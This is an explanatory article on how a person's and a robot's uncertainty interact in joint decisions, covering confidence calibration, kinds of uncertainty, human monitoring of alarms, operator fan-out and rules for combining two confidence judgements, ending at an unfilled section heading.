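# Human–robot uncertainty: how a person's doubt and a robot's doubt combine in joint decisions

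## What are a person and a robot each unsure about?

Human–robot uncertainty is the doubt a person and a robot have when making a decision together. Either may be unsure about the world, about the other, or about what the person wants done. Researchers study the subject mostly within human–robot interaction, the field concerned with how people and robots work and communicate, and its vocabulary comes from statistics and the psychology of trust.

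Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making*, built a pill factory's packing station in a laboratory to see how people act on what a robot shows. In their scenario, a problem on the production line may have left some pills defective. A robot arm checks a box, shows how sure it is about the contents and puts the box into a package. A worker adds a second box, which the problem did not affect, closes the package and decides whether it is ready to ship or should go back for more testing.

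Neither the worker nor the arm knows whether the pills are good. That is uncertainty in the plain sense: not knowing which of several possibilities is true or will happen. To call the arm "unsure" is shorthand for a fact about its software, which spreads probability over more than one possibility. Confidence is the probability that a person or robot gives to its own answer being right. Calibration is the match between confidence and success, and Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the condition for a robot as

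P(success | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1.

The robot should succeed in 80% of the attempts to which it gave an 80% chance of success. Checking this takes a long record of boxes and their outcomes, which a worker in her first week does not have.

Trust and reliance both describe the worker. Trust is her attitude that the robot will help in a situation where it could fail her. Reliance is whether she acts on the robot's judgement, for example by shipping the box because the arm showed high confidence, or overrides it. A worker who distrusts the arm may still rely on it when the lorry is waiting. Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its reliability justifies, so despite its name it describes behaviour rather than attitude.

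### Where the doubt comes from

Schömbs and colleagues trace some of the robot's doubt to noisy sensors and to the training data of the neural networks that recognise objects. Glare on the foil spoils the picture, and a network trained on undamaged boxes has little basis for recognising a dented one. A systematic review of service robots, *Embodied AI with Foundation Models for Mobile Service Robots* (2025), adds ambiguity in what people say, things the robot cannot currently observe, and surroundings that change while it works. Those surroundings include the worker, who may reach across the arm's path or change her mind about a package.

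A robot can also be more confident than it should be. The review gives the example of a robot that keeps driving confidently through a dim hallway after losing its visual information. Many programs that combine signals from several sensors assume that each sensor stays as reliable as it was at the start, so a camera failure doesn't lower the confidence of the final estimate.

Like the arm, the worker is unsure about the pills. She is also unsure how well the arm judges them and what its signals mean. She may never have decided how large a risk of a bad pill is acceptable, and no sensor reading would answer that question.

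### Doubt that information removes, and chance that it does not

Statisticians divide uncertainty into two kinds. In the usual version, set out in the review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025), more information could reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. The pills in the box are already either sound or spoiled, so doubt about them is epistemic, and a laboratory test would remove it. Doubt about whether the next box will slip from the gripper is closer to aleatoric. The worker's choice depends on this difference, because the "more testing" pile makes sense only for doubts that a test can remove.

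*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that, for many practical sources of uncertainty, the split between randomness and missing knowledge depends on the chosen model. A richer model, which tracks more hidden variables, can make apparent noise predictable. For example, a pressure sensor in the gripper could let the robot predict some of the slips that had seemed random.

Machine-learning researchers often go a step further and equate epistemic uncertainty with whatever more training data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that the two do not coincide. The standard decomposition is

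H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D),

averaged over the possible data. Y is the answer in question, D the data so far and J a hidden fact on which the answer depends. H measures uncertainty, and I (mutual information) measures how much knowing J would tell about Y. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the second the epistemic part.

Suppose J is the hidden result of a coin flip. All the training examples come from a place where the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to J, but we want to predict the label in a second place, where it equals J. Anyone who knew J would know that label, so the first term is zero and all the uncertainty is epistemic. Yet a million more examples from the first place would leave the odds at fifty-fifty, while one example from the second would reveal the answer. Young therefore counts three kinds of uncertainty: chance, doubt that more of the same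 data can remove, and doubt that only data from somewhere else can remove.

An arm that has only ever photographed sealed boxes is in this last position if the defect is chemical. Its doubt would remain after ten thousand more photographs, but opening one box might reduce it a great deal. Engineers often measure a robot's epistemic doubt by training several networks separately and checking how much they disagree. Young shows that under some training conditions this disagreement shrinks to zero while the doubt does not shrink, so the measure could miss the arm's doubt entirely.

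### Uncertain, vague or ambiguous

Much of a robot's doubt also comes from the instructions it receives, and researchers describe this doubt inconsistently. In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) found studies that treat "uncertainty" and "ambiguity" as synonyms, and others that use one term or the other for the same phenomenon. They propose distinguishing between uncertainty, vagueness and ambiguity.

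- Uncertainty is a state of incomplete knowledge. A person asks the robot to pick up the toy car from under the table, and the robot cannot see from where it stands whether a car is there.
- Vagueness belongs to concepts without sharp boundaries. "Clean this table thoroughly" does not fix how clean is clean enough.
- Ambiguity means that an expression has two or more distinct readings. "Pick up the apple on the table" is ambiguous when several apples are lying there.

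An instruction can be both ambiguous and vague. In a room with several tables, "Move closer to the table" is ambiguous about which table is meant and vague about how much closer to move.

Distinguishing these kinds of doubt is useful because their remedies differ. For the toy car, Sun and colleagues would have the robot move and look. If the robot doesn't know which apple the person meant, a question might help, but looking harder won't. With "thoroughly", even a question may fail, because the person may not have a threshold in mind until somebody asks for one. The worker who tells the arm to set aside "risky" boxes may not have one either.

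The scheme rests on dictionary definitions and worked examples, and its categories overlap. Sun and colleagues match one type of vagueness, which comes from the robot's limited knowledge, to epistemic uncertainty. They classify a passing noise that garbles a spoken command as ambiguity, and align it with aleatoric uncertainty. An ambiguous command also leaves the robot uncertain, in the broad sense of the word, about which apple the person wants. It seems best to use "vagueness" and "ambiguity" for the sources of a doubt, and "uncertainty" for the resulting state.

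### The uncertainty loop

The person and the robot also each have to find out about the other's doubt. *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction* (Leusmann, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this exchange as a cycle of six steps. In the table below, the middle column paraphrases the paper's definitions, and the right-hand column applies them to the pills.

| Step | What it covers | At the packing station |
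|---|---|---|
| 1. Human input | How well the person understands the doubt that the robot expresses | The worker takes a slow movement of the arm as a sign of doubt |
| 2. Human uncertainty | The person's doubt about their own actions | She wavers between shipping and testing |
| 3. Human output | How well the person expresses doubt | She frowns, or mutters "I suppose so" |
| 4. Robot input | How well the robot recognises that expression | A program classifies the frown in a camera image |
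| 5. Robot uncertainty | How accurately the robot understands the world | The software gives this box a 90% chance of being sound |
| 6. Robot output | How well the robot expresses its doubt | The arm slows down, or a small screen shows a graphic |

After the sixth step, the worker reads the arm again. Steps 2 and 5 are doubts about a matter at hand. The other four steps are about transmitting doubt, and at each of them a doubt can get lost, grow or shrink. Step 4 also adds doubt because, as Leusmann and colleagues note, the programs that detect human uncertainty are themselves machine-learning models with internal uncertainty.

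Suppose glare hides a crack in the foil, and the software gives the box a score of 95% when 70% would have been right. The screen displays the score correctly, and the worker reads it correctly. She had noticed that the box felt light, but the high score reduces her doubt, and she puts the package on the shipment pile without hesitating. If the arm's software learns from her reactions, it works as intended and records her lack of hesitation as agreement, so the next box with glare on it gets an even higher score.

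The person or the robot can also misjudge how sure the other is. Suppose the software correctly gives a box a 95% chance of being sound, but a stiff cable slows the arm. The worker has learned to read slowness as doubt, so she sends good pills to the laboratory. Then a ringing telephone makes her hesitate over the next package, and the camera program classifies this as doubt about the pills.

Leusmann and colleagues propose the loop as a concept and did not test it in an experiment. They cite findings for individual steps, such as that listeners estimate a speaker's certainty reasonably well, but they don't measure how large an error at one step becomes by the next. The loop is useful as a list of places to look for problems, but its definitions leave out some kinds of doubt. They limit the person's uncertainty to the person's own actions and the robot's to the world. Step 2 also needs to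 include the worker's doubt about the pills, and step 5 the robot's doubt about what she wants.

### Why a score is not yet a probability

When a robot makes a decision, engineers can read a score for that case from its software, but they can't read its accuracy. Accuracy is the share of right answers across many cases, and measuring it requires comparing the answers with the truth. A worker can use the score to judge how often such cases turn out well only if somebody has checked that it is calibrated. Step 5 of the loop proposal therefore needs correcting where Leusmann and colleagues write that a robot's uncertainty, unlike a person's, can be directly measured, "as it is just the prediction accuracy of an action".

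A current robot's confidence can be a poor guide to whether it will succeed. Many robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. One such model, OpenVLA, describes each movement by seven components and assigns probabilities to the possible values of each. Zollo and Zemel measured the robot's confidence before its first movement by averaging the highest probability from each component. They then compared that confidence with the outcomes of 500 simulated attempts per group of household tasks. In the group where OpenVLA did worst, it succeeded 53% of the time, and its confidence differed from the actual success rate by 38 percentage points on average. Its Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.40, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering "50%" every time.

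The same model's calibration error was only 6 points in a group of easier tasks, where it succeeded 88% of the time. But a high success rate doesn't guarantee good calibration: another model, UniVLA, completed 97% of the attempts in one group with a calibration error of 16 points.

A high confidence score means that the network has concentrated its probability on one next movement, which is "not a known probability of task success" (Godwin 2026, *CalVLA*). Zollo and Zemel found that confidence can therefore stay high after an irreversible failure, since an arm that has dropped the box may still have a very clear next movement. Godwin tested whether a score of this type is at least lower for failed runs than for successful ones. In simulation, a failed run of OpenVLA had lower confidence than a successful one about 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Retraining the model on records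 of which runs had succeeded raised the figure to 73%, while the task completion rate fell from 58% to 55%. These results come from one model on one simulated set of tasks, so the exact numbers will not carry over to other robots.

Engineers can turn a raw score into something closer to a probability if they have a record of outcomes. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, do this in two stages. A small network first scores how familiar the current situation is from successful demonstrations, but this score is not a probability. They then fit a simple S-shaped curve, p = 1/(1 + e^−(αs + β)), to runs that people have labelled as successes or failures, choosing α and β so that the output p for a score s agrees with the recorded results as well as possible. Because the fit depends on those recorded runs, it may no longer hold if the factory changes its lamps or its supplier of foil.

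The worker needs more than calibration. If nine boxes in ten are sound, an arm that shows 90% for every box is perfectly calibrated, but that doesn't help her choose which ones to test.

### Which proposition is in doubt?

Even a calibrated confidence score doesn't show what the robot is unsure about. The last chapter of *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Benedict Quartey's October 2026 doctoral thesis on verifiable robots, addresses this problem. A robot may be unsure which object a phrase refers to, whether a movement will have its intended effect, or whether its internal map still matches the room. Quartey (2026) writes that "a single confidence score can obscure those differences" and wants each doubt attached to a particular proposition and to the decision that depends on it. The arm might show 60% because it cannot tell which of two boxes the worker meant, in which case she should answer a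 question, or because of glare, in which case somebody should turn the box.

Several confidence scores can be hard to combine. If the arm is 90% confident that it has the right box, 90% that the pills are sound and 90% that the placement is safe, multiplying gives 73% for all three. That is correct only if the three can fail independently. An arm that has picked the wrong box may be wrong about all of them, and Quartey warns that a robot's components may agree because they share a mistake. The thesis proposes this as a direction for research and does not test it. Zollo and Zemel measured something similar on a smaller scale. Calibration error differed by up to a factor of two among the seven components of one movement, a difference that the average does not show.

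The pill station shows how easy it is to lose track of which proposition a robot's confidence refers to. In one passage of their paper, Schömbs and colleagues say the display shows the arm's confidence that the boxes are defective, and in another they say it shows its confidence that they are not. A worker who sees 19% should send the box for testing if the number is the arm's confidence that the box is not defective, but has much less reason to if it is the arm's confidence that the box is defective.

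## Why judge the pair and not the robot alone?

If the factory relabels the pill station's display so that every worker knows what "19%" refers to, fewer bad boxes leave the factory. The arm is no more accurate than before, so a test of the arm alone would give the same score. Only a test of the arm and the worker together, as one decision-maker, would show the improvement.

### Drawing the line around the task

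In 1983, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods made the general case for judging a person and a machine together. Their paper, *Cognitive systems engineering* (reprinted as Hollnagel and Woods, 1999), contrasted their approach with a tradition that studied people and machines mainly at the physical and physiological level. An engineer in that tradition might ask whether the worker can reach the package without straining her back, or whether the digits on the screen are large enough. Hollnagel and Woods wanted to study the thinking that the work requires.

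Hollnagel and Woods defined a cognitive system as one that behaves in a goal-oriented way, manipulates symbols and uses knowledge of the world (quoted in *engineering cognitive systems*, 2017). A person fits this definition, and so do some computer programs. Their more unusual step was to count a person and a machine working on the same task as a single cognitive system, called a joint cognitive system. In 2017 Hollnagel pointed out that "cognitive systems engineering" can mean either ordinary systems engineering that takes psychology into account or the engineering of joint cognitive systems. He and Woods had meant the second from the start. In that sense, the engineer is designing the pair, and the robot is one component of it.

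The two developed the idea further in *Joint Cognitive Systems: Foundations* (2005) and a companion volume on patterns (2006). *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, a handbook entry from the University of St Andrews, treats these books as the most stable form of the approach. *Foundations* draws the system's boundary by function. Roughly, something is inside the system if it matters for keeping the work under control and the system can control it. Things that matter but that the system can't control are the environment. If the task is to keep bad pills out of the shops, the arm, the display and the worker are all inside, and the foil supplier is outside. If the task is to keep the arm's motors from overheating, the worker may no longer be part of the system.

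If we judge the robot arm alone, a mislabelled display is hard even to describe as a defect. The software computed the number correctly and the worker read it correctly, but the error arose between them because the number was labelled as something else.

Judging the pair instead of the robot alone is a choice about what to study, so no experiment could refute it. It is useful only if pairs behave in ways that the robot's own score doesn't predict.

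### A detector with a person behind it

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed mathematically that this can happen. They considered factories, flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an automatic detector raises an alert and a person investigates, confirms or rejects it, and acts.

Their tool was signal detection theory. A detector gives each case a score and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. Flagging a faulty part is a hit, and flagging a good part is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold produces more of both. From the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F one can calculate two separate properties:

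d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the scores separate faulty parts from good ones. The criterion c describes where the threshold sits, and a negative c means a detector that is quick to flag. As Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, note, the same measures apply to a person, a machine or the two together, so all three can go on one scale.

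In Sorkin and Woods's model, the person and the detector each observe the situation through a noisy channel, and some of the noise is shared, as when glare spoils both a photograph and a worker's view. They found that the pair's results depend heavily on how the detector's threshold interacts with how the person monitors. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the detector alone the best balance of hits and false alarms, but in the analysis that setting does not give the best results for the pair.

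A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why. Suppose people look only at flagged parts, check a share r of the flags, and always recognise a real fault when they check. Then the pair's hit rate is

H(pair) = H × r.

Lowering the threshold raises H, but r tends to fall as flags pile up and fewer of them turn out to be real. The pair catches more faults only while H rises by a larger proportion than r falls.

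In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 parts, 20 are faulty. Robot A flags 95% of the faulty parts and 10% of the good ones. Robot B flags 80% of the faulty parts and 1% of the good ones. People have learned that most of A's flags are false, so they check only half of them, but they check all of B's.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty parts flagged | 19 | 16 |
| Good parts flagged | 98 | about 10 |
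| Share of flags that are real | 16% | 62% |
| Flags that people check | about 58 of 117 | all 26 or so |
| Faults the pair catches | 9.5 | 16 |

If the factory scrapped every flagged part, A would be the better choice whenever a missed fault cost more than about 29 wasted good parts, because A finds three more faults but raises 88 more false alarms. When people check the flagged parts first, A is the worse choice whatever a missed fault costs, because the pair that includes A misses more faults and also checks more good parts.

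B wins without being a much better detector than A. Its d′ is 3.2, against 2.9 for A. If the engineers raised A's threshold until it flagged only 80% of the faulty parts, it would flag about 1.9% of the good ones, on the usual normal-curve assumption, for a total of about 34 flagged parts. People who checked all of them would also catch 16 faults.

However, the ranking depends on r. If people checked more than 84% of A's flags, about 99 of the 117, the pair with A would catch more than the pair with B. The share they actually check depends on the inspectors and how busy they are, so testing the robot alone cannot measure it.

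### How many alarms do people answer?

The best measurements of r come from experiments with warning lights on a computer screen, not from robots. In the first of four experiments in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed a control station, which showed a green or red light for each. The students either let each container through or sent it for reworking, while also doing sums for ordering chemicals.

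The detector had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40% in all five groups. The experimenters varied only how common bad containers were, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% in one group to 90% in another. By the second half of the session, students acted on about 16% of the alarms when 10% were true, and on nearly all of them when 70% or more were true. A test of the detector alone would have found the same hit and false-alarm rates in every group.

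Ignoring alarms was often sensible here. Students gained as many points for a right decision as they lost for a wrong one, so when fewer than half the alarms were true, they made the most correct decisions by ignoring them all. They also had no way to check an alarm. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave people access to the underlying data, and those people ignored far fewer alarms. The benefit persisted when each check took more effort, but it was weaker when the experimenters added another task. The inspectors in the parts example can check too, so they might well look at most of A's flags if they have time, though checking only half is more plausible on a busy line.

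Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested something close to the parts example, again with alarms on a screen. They compared a lenient and a strict alarm of equal sensitivity in a similar simulated plant. The lenient alarm's red lights were correct 43% of the time and the strict alarm's 69%. These figures imply that the lenient alarm by itself missed about one in thirty bad containers, and the strict one about a quarter. Yet the people working with the strict alarm let the fewest bad containers through. They responded to every alarm, while most people with the lenient alarm responded to only some.

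Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found the opposite in a cockpit study. Student pilots steered with a joystick while an alert warned of aircraft on a collision course. Twelve pilots had an alert that produced as many false alarms as misses, and another twelve had one that produced four false alarms for every miss. The two alerts differed little in sensitivity, but the group whose alert gave more false alarms detected conflicts much better (d′ of 3.4 against 1.9) and steered more accurately.

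The two results are easier to reconcile given how often the alarms were true. Half the aircraft in the cockpit study were on a collision course, so even the alert with many false alarms was right about 70% of the time, much like the strict alarm in the chemical plant. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, willingness to respond jumped somewhere between 50% and 70% true alarms. Designers may be able to lower a threshold with little harm as long as most alarms stay true, but lose the operator's cooperation when most are false. However, this interpretation draws on three different tasks. The pilots could also see the traffic for themselves, and Wickens and Colcombe say that they cannot fully explain so large a gain.

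### Alarms that show how likely they are

A likelihood alarm has several levels instead of just on and off, say amber for "possibly" and red for "probably", which makes it an early form of uncertainty display. Robert Sorkin and two colleagues tested the idea in 1988 with people who were also doing a tracking task. According to Wickens and Colcombe's summary, the graded alarm made no difference to the tracking, but when the tracking was difficult, people did better on the task that the alarm supported.

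Later screen experiments had conflicting results. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, found that people reported more trust in a likelihood alarm than in an on-off alarm, complied with it more and did better on both of their tasks. Letting them verify the alerts improved their decisions with either alarm, but worsened their performance on the other task only with the on-off alarm. Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from a middle alert level, and pilots in one of their two experiments steered slightly worse with it.

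The way people used the extra levels may explain some of the disagreement. Zirk and colleagues also tested a four-level alarm, whose red lights were correct 88% of the time, its amber ones 50% and its yellow ones 18%. Ten of the 14 people who used it ignored nearly all the yellow lights, and half the group answered nearly all the amber ones, so many of them were in effect using four levels as two. The group was better at telling good containers from bad than people with the lenient on-off alarm were, but did not miss significantly fewer bad ones. Whether a finer signal is worth adding therefore depends on how its users will group the levels, which designers can only find out by watching them.

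### One person, several robots

When one person supervises several robots, her attention limits what the team can do. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced a measure of that limit called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can keep usefully busy. If a robot can work unattended for a "neglect time" N, and each round of instructions takes an interaction time I, then

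fan-out = (N + I) / I.

A robot that works alone for 60 seconds and needs 15 seconds of instruction gives a fan-out of five.

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fan-Out Revisited* that N mixes up how long the robot can carry on by itself with how long the person thinks it can. In the example, a cautious supervisor who returns to each robot after 30 seconds can serve only three robots, because (30 + 15)/15 = 3. If she has five robots and expects each to last 90 seconds, each stands idle for 30 of every 105 seconds, so on average about 3.6 of the five are active. The robot's ability sets the upper limit, and misjudging that ability in either direction takes the team below it. In their experiment, the two most common earlier models predicted more robots than people managed, and the new model came closer.

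Perkins, Sevil and Johnson built two simulated escape rooms for *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (2025), in which a player sends robots to fetch keys and open locks before time runs out. In the simpler version, the robots travel in straight lines. The player estimates how long each will be busy, and the program calculates the true time. The other version hides the colours of the keys and adds walls and passing traffic. A robot may have to find a new route or may get stuck behind another, so the program can only estimate how long it would have kept going.

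Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025) then examined the effect of uncertainty directly in *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams*. They used a new test environment in which complications came from the surroundings, the robots' behaviour and the interaction with the person. The new model again predicted fan-out more accurately than the two older ones. After a correction for measurement error, its predictions also stayed below a fixed ceiling, which the older models lack. The study supports treating the number of robots one person can manage as a property of a particular team in particular conditions, rather than as a fixed rule such as "six robots per person". That number depends partly on the person's uncertainty about when a robot will next need her attention.

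*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) is a doctoral thesis with three experiments. Perkins concludes that the number of robots one person can handle depends on how well the robots' abilities match the way the person divides their attention, not just on the robots' autonomy. A person can handle more robots by giving orders to whole groups, but then sees less of each robot and has less control over it.

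All of these are simulations, but field experience suggests the same thing. *GURU* (2026) recounts that in trials for a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one person could supervise 100 robots of various kinds, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey, warns that as robots are added, operators lose track of the situation and can miss moments when they should intervene. A robot that passed every test with an attentive supervisor could therefore fail in such a team, even with the same software.

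### Objections

One objection to joint testing is that the results depend on which people are tested. *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019) notes that differences between users may account for more of the variation in a system's performance than its design or their training does. If so, a joint score from Berlin students may be a poor guide to how the night shift at a packing plant would perform. Even within one group, people can differ so much that an average describes hardly any of them. In the alarm experiments, of the 35 students whose alarms were true at most half the time, 16 ignored nearly all the alarms, 16 answered some, and three answered practically every one.

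Differences between people are a good reason to report the spread of results as well as the average, but not to leave people out of the test. How much people differ depends partly on the machine. In the study by Zirk and colleagues, every participant had the same number of misses and false alarms with the strict alarm, while results with the other alarms varied from person to person. Testing the alarm alone could not have revealed this difference.

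Joint tests also take more effort. Zollo and Zemel could run 500 simulated attempts for each group of robot tasks without recruiting anybody, whereas Manzey and colleagues needed 256 participants for four experiments on one type of alarm. Field trials take even more effort. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson and colleagues (2022) compared human–robot teams with fully autonomous robots over 16 real search-and-rescue missions. According to *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), operators helped when they redirected robots to cover the ground better or get through difficult terrain, but at other times their interventions were unnecessary or harmful. Sixteen missions can reveal such cases but are too few to estimate precisely how often each occurs. Findings from one team may not hold for the next, as the opposite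 results from the chemical plant and the cockpit suggest.

Models reduce the amount of testing that pairs need. An engineer can measure once how the share of flags that inspectors check varies with the share that are real, calculate H × r for every possible threshold, and then test only the most promising thresholds with people. The fan-out model works in a similar way. Results for a robot alone can also transfer poorly. A detector that is right in 90% of its alarms where faults are common may be right in only 10% where they are rare, even with the same hit and false-alarm rates in both places.

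Assigning blame is the hardest of these problems. With robot A, 10.5 faults get past the pair. The robot failed to flag one of them, and people failed to check the other 9.5, which it had flagged. With robot B, four faults get past, and the robot flagged none of them. A manufacturer who must answer for every unflagged fault will therefore prefer to sell A, even though more than twice as many faulty parts reach customers. Zirk and colleagues similarly doubted that alarm developers would build a strict alarm if they could be held responsible for the events it misses.

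A factory can measure the pair's performance and still record what each member did. If it logs every flag, check and outcome, it can report both the joint result and the stage at which each fault slipped through. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* asks for similar records when control of a robot changes hands, so that each change can be traced to the person who approved it. But a log won't settle whether the inspectors, the manager who allowed time for 58 checks, or the engineer who chose the threshold is to blame for the 9.5 unchecked faults. Regulators sometimes avoid the question by keeping the team small. Under current US civil rules, nobody may be the pilot in command of more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. This makes it clear who is responsible, but gives up the advantages of having one pilot fly several drones.

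### What a test of the robot alone is good for

When people look only at what the robot flags, the pair can't find more faults than the robot does. With B, even careful inspectors will catch at most 16 of the 20 faults, and testing B alone is enough to show this. Better sensitivity in the machine also tends to improve the pair's performance, a pattern for which Wickens and Colcombe cite several studies, so a solo test is an easy way to discard weak candidates. A good solo result doesn't guarantee a good pair, since some pairs do worse than the person would have done alone.

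Solo tests also help with repairs. If a pair catches fewer faults than it did last month, the cause may be a dirty camera or an overworked inspector, and running the robot alone on parts whose condition is already known will show which. In some decisions, the person has no time to take part. When a box starts to slip from the gripper, the software has a fraction of a second to tighten the grip, so the robot's solo score is the relevant measure for that decision.

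## How can a person's confidence and a robot's be combined?

Suppose the robot arm at the packing station shows 80% confidence that a box is sound, while the worker, who noticed that the box felt light, is 70% sure the pills are spoiled. There is time to consider the case, but the box can go onto only one pile. Much of the theory of how to combine two such opinions comes from experiments on pairs of people.

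### Two people and a faint image

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, showed pairs of people two displays in quick succession, each for 85 milliseconds. Each display held six striped patches in a ring, and in one display a single patch had slightly more contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose the display they thought held the odd patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer, and then they learned the correct one.

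Bahrami and colleagues measured each person's sensitivity, s, which is higher when the person can reliably detect smaller differences in contrast. They then compared four accounts of what two people might share, each of which implies an upper limit on the pair's sensitivity. The last two columns of the table show that limit when the better member has a sensitivity of 1.0, for each of two possible partners.

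| What the two share | Pair's sensitivity | Partner at 0.8 | Partner at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their choices, with a coin toss to settle disagreements | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Their choices, and a record of who is usually right | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Their confidence in each answer | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| What each of them saw, and how reliable it is | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.28 | 1.04 |

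In the first experiment, 15 pairs whose members had similar sensitivities did significantly better than the better member alone, so they must have shared more than their choices. To test whether they shared their confidence or what each person saw, Bahrami and colleagues ran 11 more pairs and, on random trials, added visual noise to one or both people's displays without telling them. The pairs still gained when both people or neither had the noise. When only one had it, the gain vanished, and most pairs in which one member had less than 40% of the other's sensitivity did worse than the better member alone. This loss is expected if people share confidence, whereas sharing what each person saw would never do harm.

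Another 14 pairs could tell each other only their choices. They learned after every trial who had been right, but did no better than the better member of each pair did alone. But 11 pairs who could talk freely still gained, even though they never learned the right answers. The benefit therefore came from hearing how sure the other person was on each trial, and knowing who was usually right could not replace it.

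The formula for shared confidence follows from a short calculation. Suppose a person perceives the contrast difference Δ blurred by random noise of size σ, so that s = 1/σ up to a constant. Their confidence is the perceived difference divided by σ, with a plus sign for one display and a minus sign for the other. The pair adds the two numbers and answers according to the sign of the sum. On average the sum is Δ(s₁ + s₂). Each number carries noise of size 1, and two independent noises of size 1 add up to a noise of size √2, so the pair performs like a single observer with sensitivity (s₁ + s₂)/√2. As *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* notes, whether this beats the better member depends on how similar the two are. If r is the weaker member's sensitivity divided by the stronger one's, then

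pair ÷ better member = (1 + r)/√2,

which is greater than 1 only if r > √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41. The weaker member needs more than about 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity for the pair to gain.

A weak partner does harm in this model because each person compares an impression only with their own noise. Someone who sees little more than noise will still have some strong impressions, and the pair gives them full weight. If both people first multiplied their confidence by their own sensitivity, the sum would reach √(s₁² + s₂²), and even a very weak partner would do no harm. People in the noise experiment could hardly make this correction, because the noise came and went from trial to trial. The 41% limit applies to pairs that take each other's confidence at face value. A human–robot pair need not do that, because engineers can measure the robot's average sensitivity in advance.

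### Taking the surer answer

Two people's confidence can be combined without the people meeting. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) had 38 people do the same kind of task alone and rate their confidence in each answer. He put the ratings on a common scale, paired people of similar accuracy, and took the more confident member's answer on each trial, a rule called maximum confidence slating. The answers chosen this way were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair and 67.0% for the weaker one. Taking the most confident answer from three people raised the figure to 71.9%.

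Slating makes the same choices as the model of shared confidence, because when two people disagree, their numbers have opposite signs and the sum takes the sign of the number that is larger in size. Slating should therefore also fail when one member is much weaker. Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, tested this on 29 real pairs and found that slating beat the stronger member only when the weaker member had more than about 60% of the stronger one's sensitivity. This limit may be higher than the model's 41% because people's ratings only loosely predicted whether they were right.

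The same pairs had also made joint decisions. Fourteen pairs could see only each other's ratings and the other 15 could also talk, but the results did not differ significantly between the two groups. When the members were nearly equal, their joint decisions were about as good as slating. When they were less equal, their decisions were better than slating, partly because pairs tended to follow the member whose confidence was more informative. People can therefore allow to some extent for an unreliable partner, which plain slating does not do.

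Slating also fails when most people make the same mistake. Koriat included pairs of lines chosen so that most people would pick the wrong one as longer. On these, the more accurate of two people was right 25% of the time, while the more confident answer was right only 17% of the time. He argues that people are more confident in answers that are widely shared, and that such answers are usually, but not always, right. For example, someone who says the capital of Australia is Sydney may well be surer than someone who says Canberra. A robot trained on labels from people could make the same mistakes as its operator, and then high confidence from either would be a poor reason to believe them.

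### Multiplying the odds

Slating picks an answer but doesn't show how sure the pair should be of it. If both confidences are calibrated and rest on independent evidence, probability theory supplies the missing number. Let A mean that the box is sound and B that it is spoiled, and suppose that the two were equally likely before anybody looked. The arm's 80% for A is odds of 4 to 1. The worker's 70% for B leaves 30% for A, or odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying them gives

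4/1 × 3/7 = 12/7,

and odds of 12 to 7 are a probability of 12/19, or 63%, for A. Slating also chooses A, because 80% is more than 70%. But a factory that ships boxes at 80% might well send one at 63% to the laboratory.

Suppose the records show that boxes the arm rates as 80% likely to be sound are sound only 60% of the time. Its 80% should then count as odds of 3 to 2. Multiplying the odds gives 3/2 × 3/7 = 9/14, so A is 39% likely and the answer should be B. Slating on the displayed numbers would still choose A.

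The calculation changes if one answer was more likely from the start. Suppose nine boxes in ten are sound and both the arm and the worker take this into account. Multiplying their odds would count the nine-in-ten figure twice, so one has to divide by it once:

combined odds = arm's odds × worker's odds ÷ starting odds.

The correction can be large. Suppose the arm is 80% sure that a box is sound and the worker is 70% sure. Both favour shipping it, but both are less sure than the 90% they would give an uninspected box, so each must have noticed something worrying. The formula combines their odds as 4 × 7/3 ÷ 9, or 28 to 27, which is a 51% probability that the box is sound.

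### When both look at the same picture

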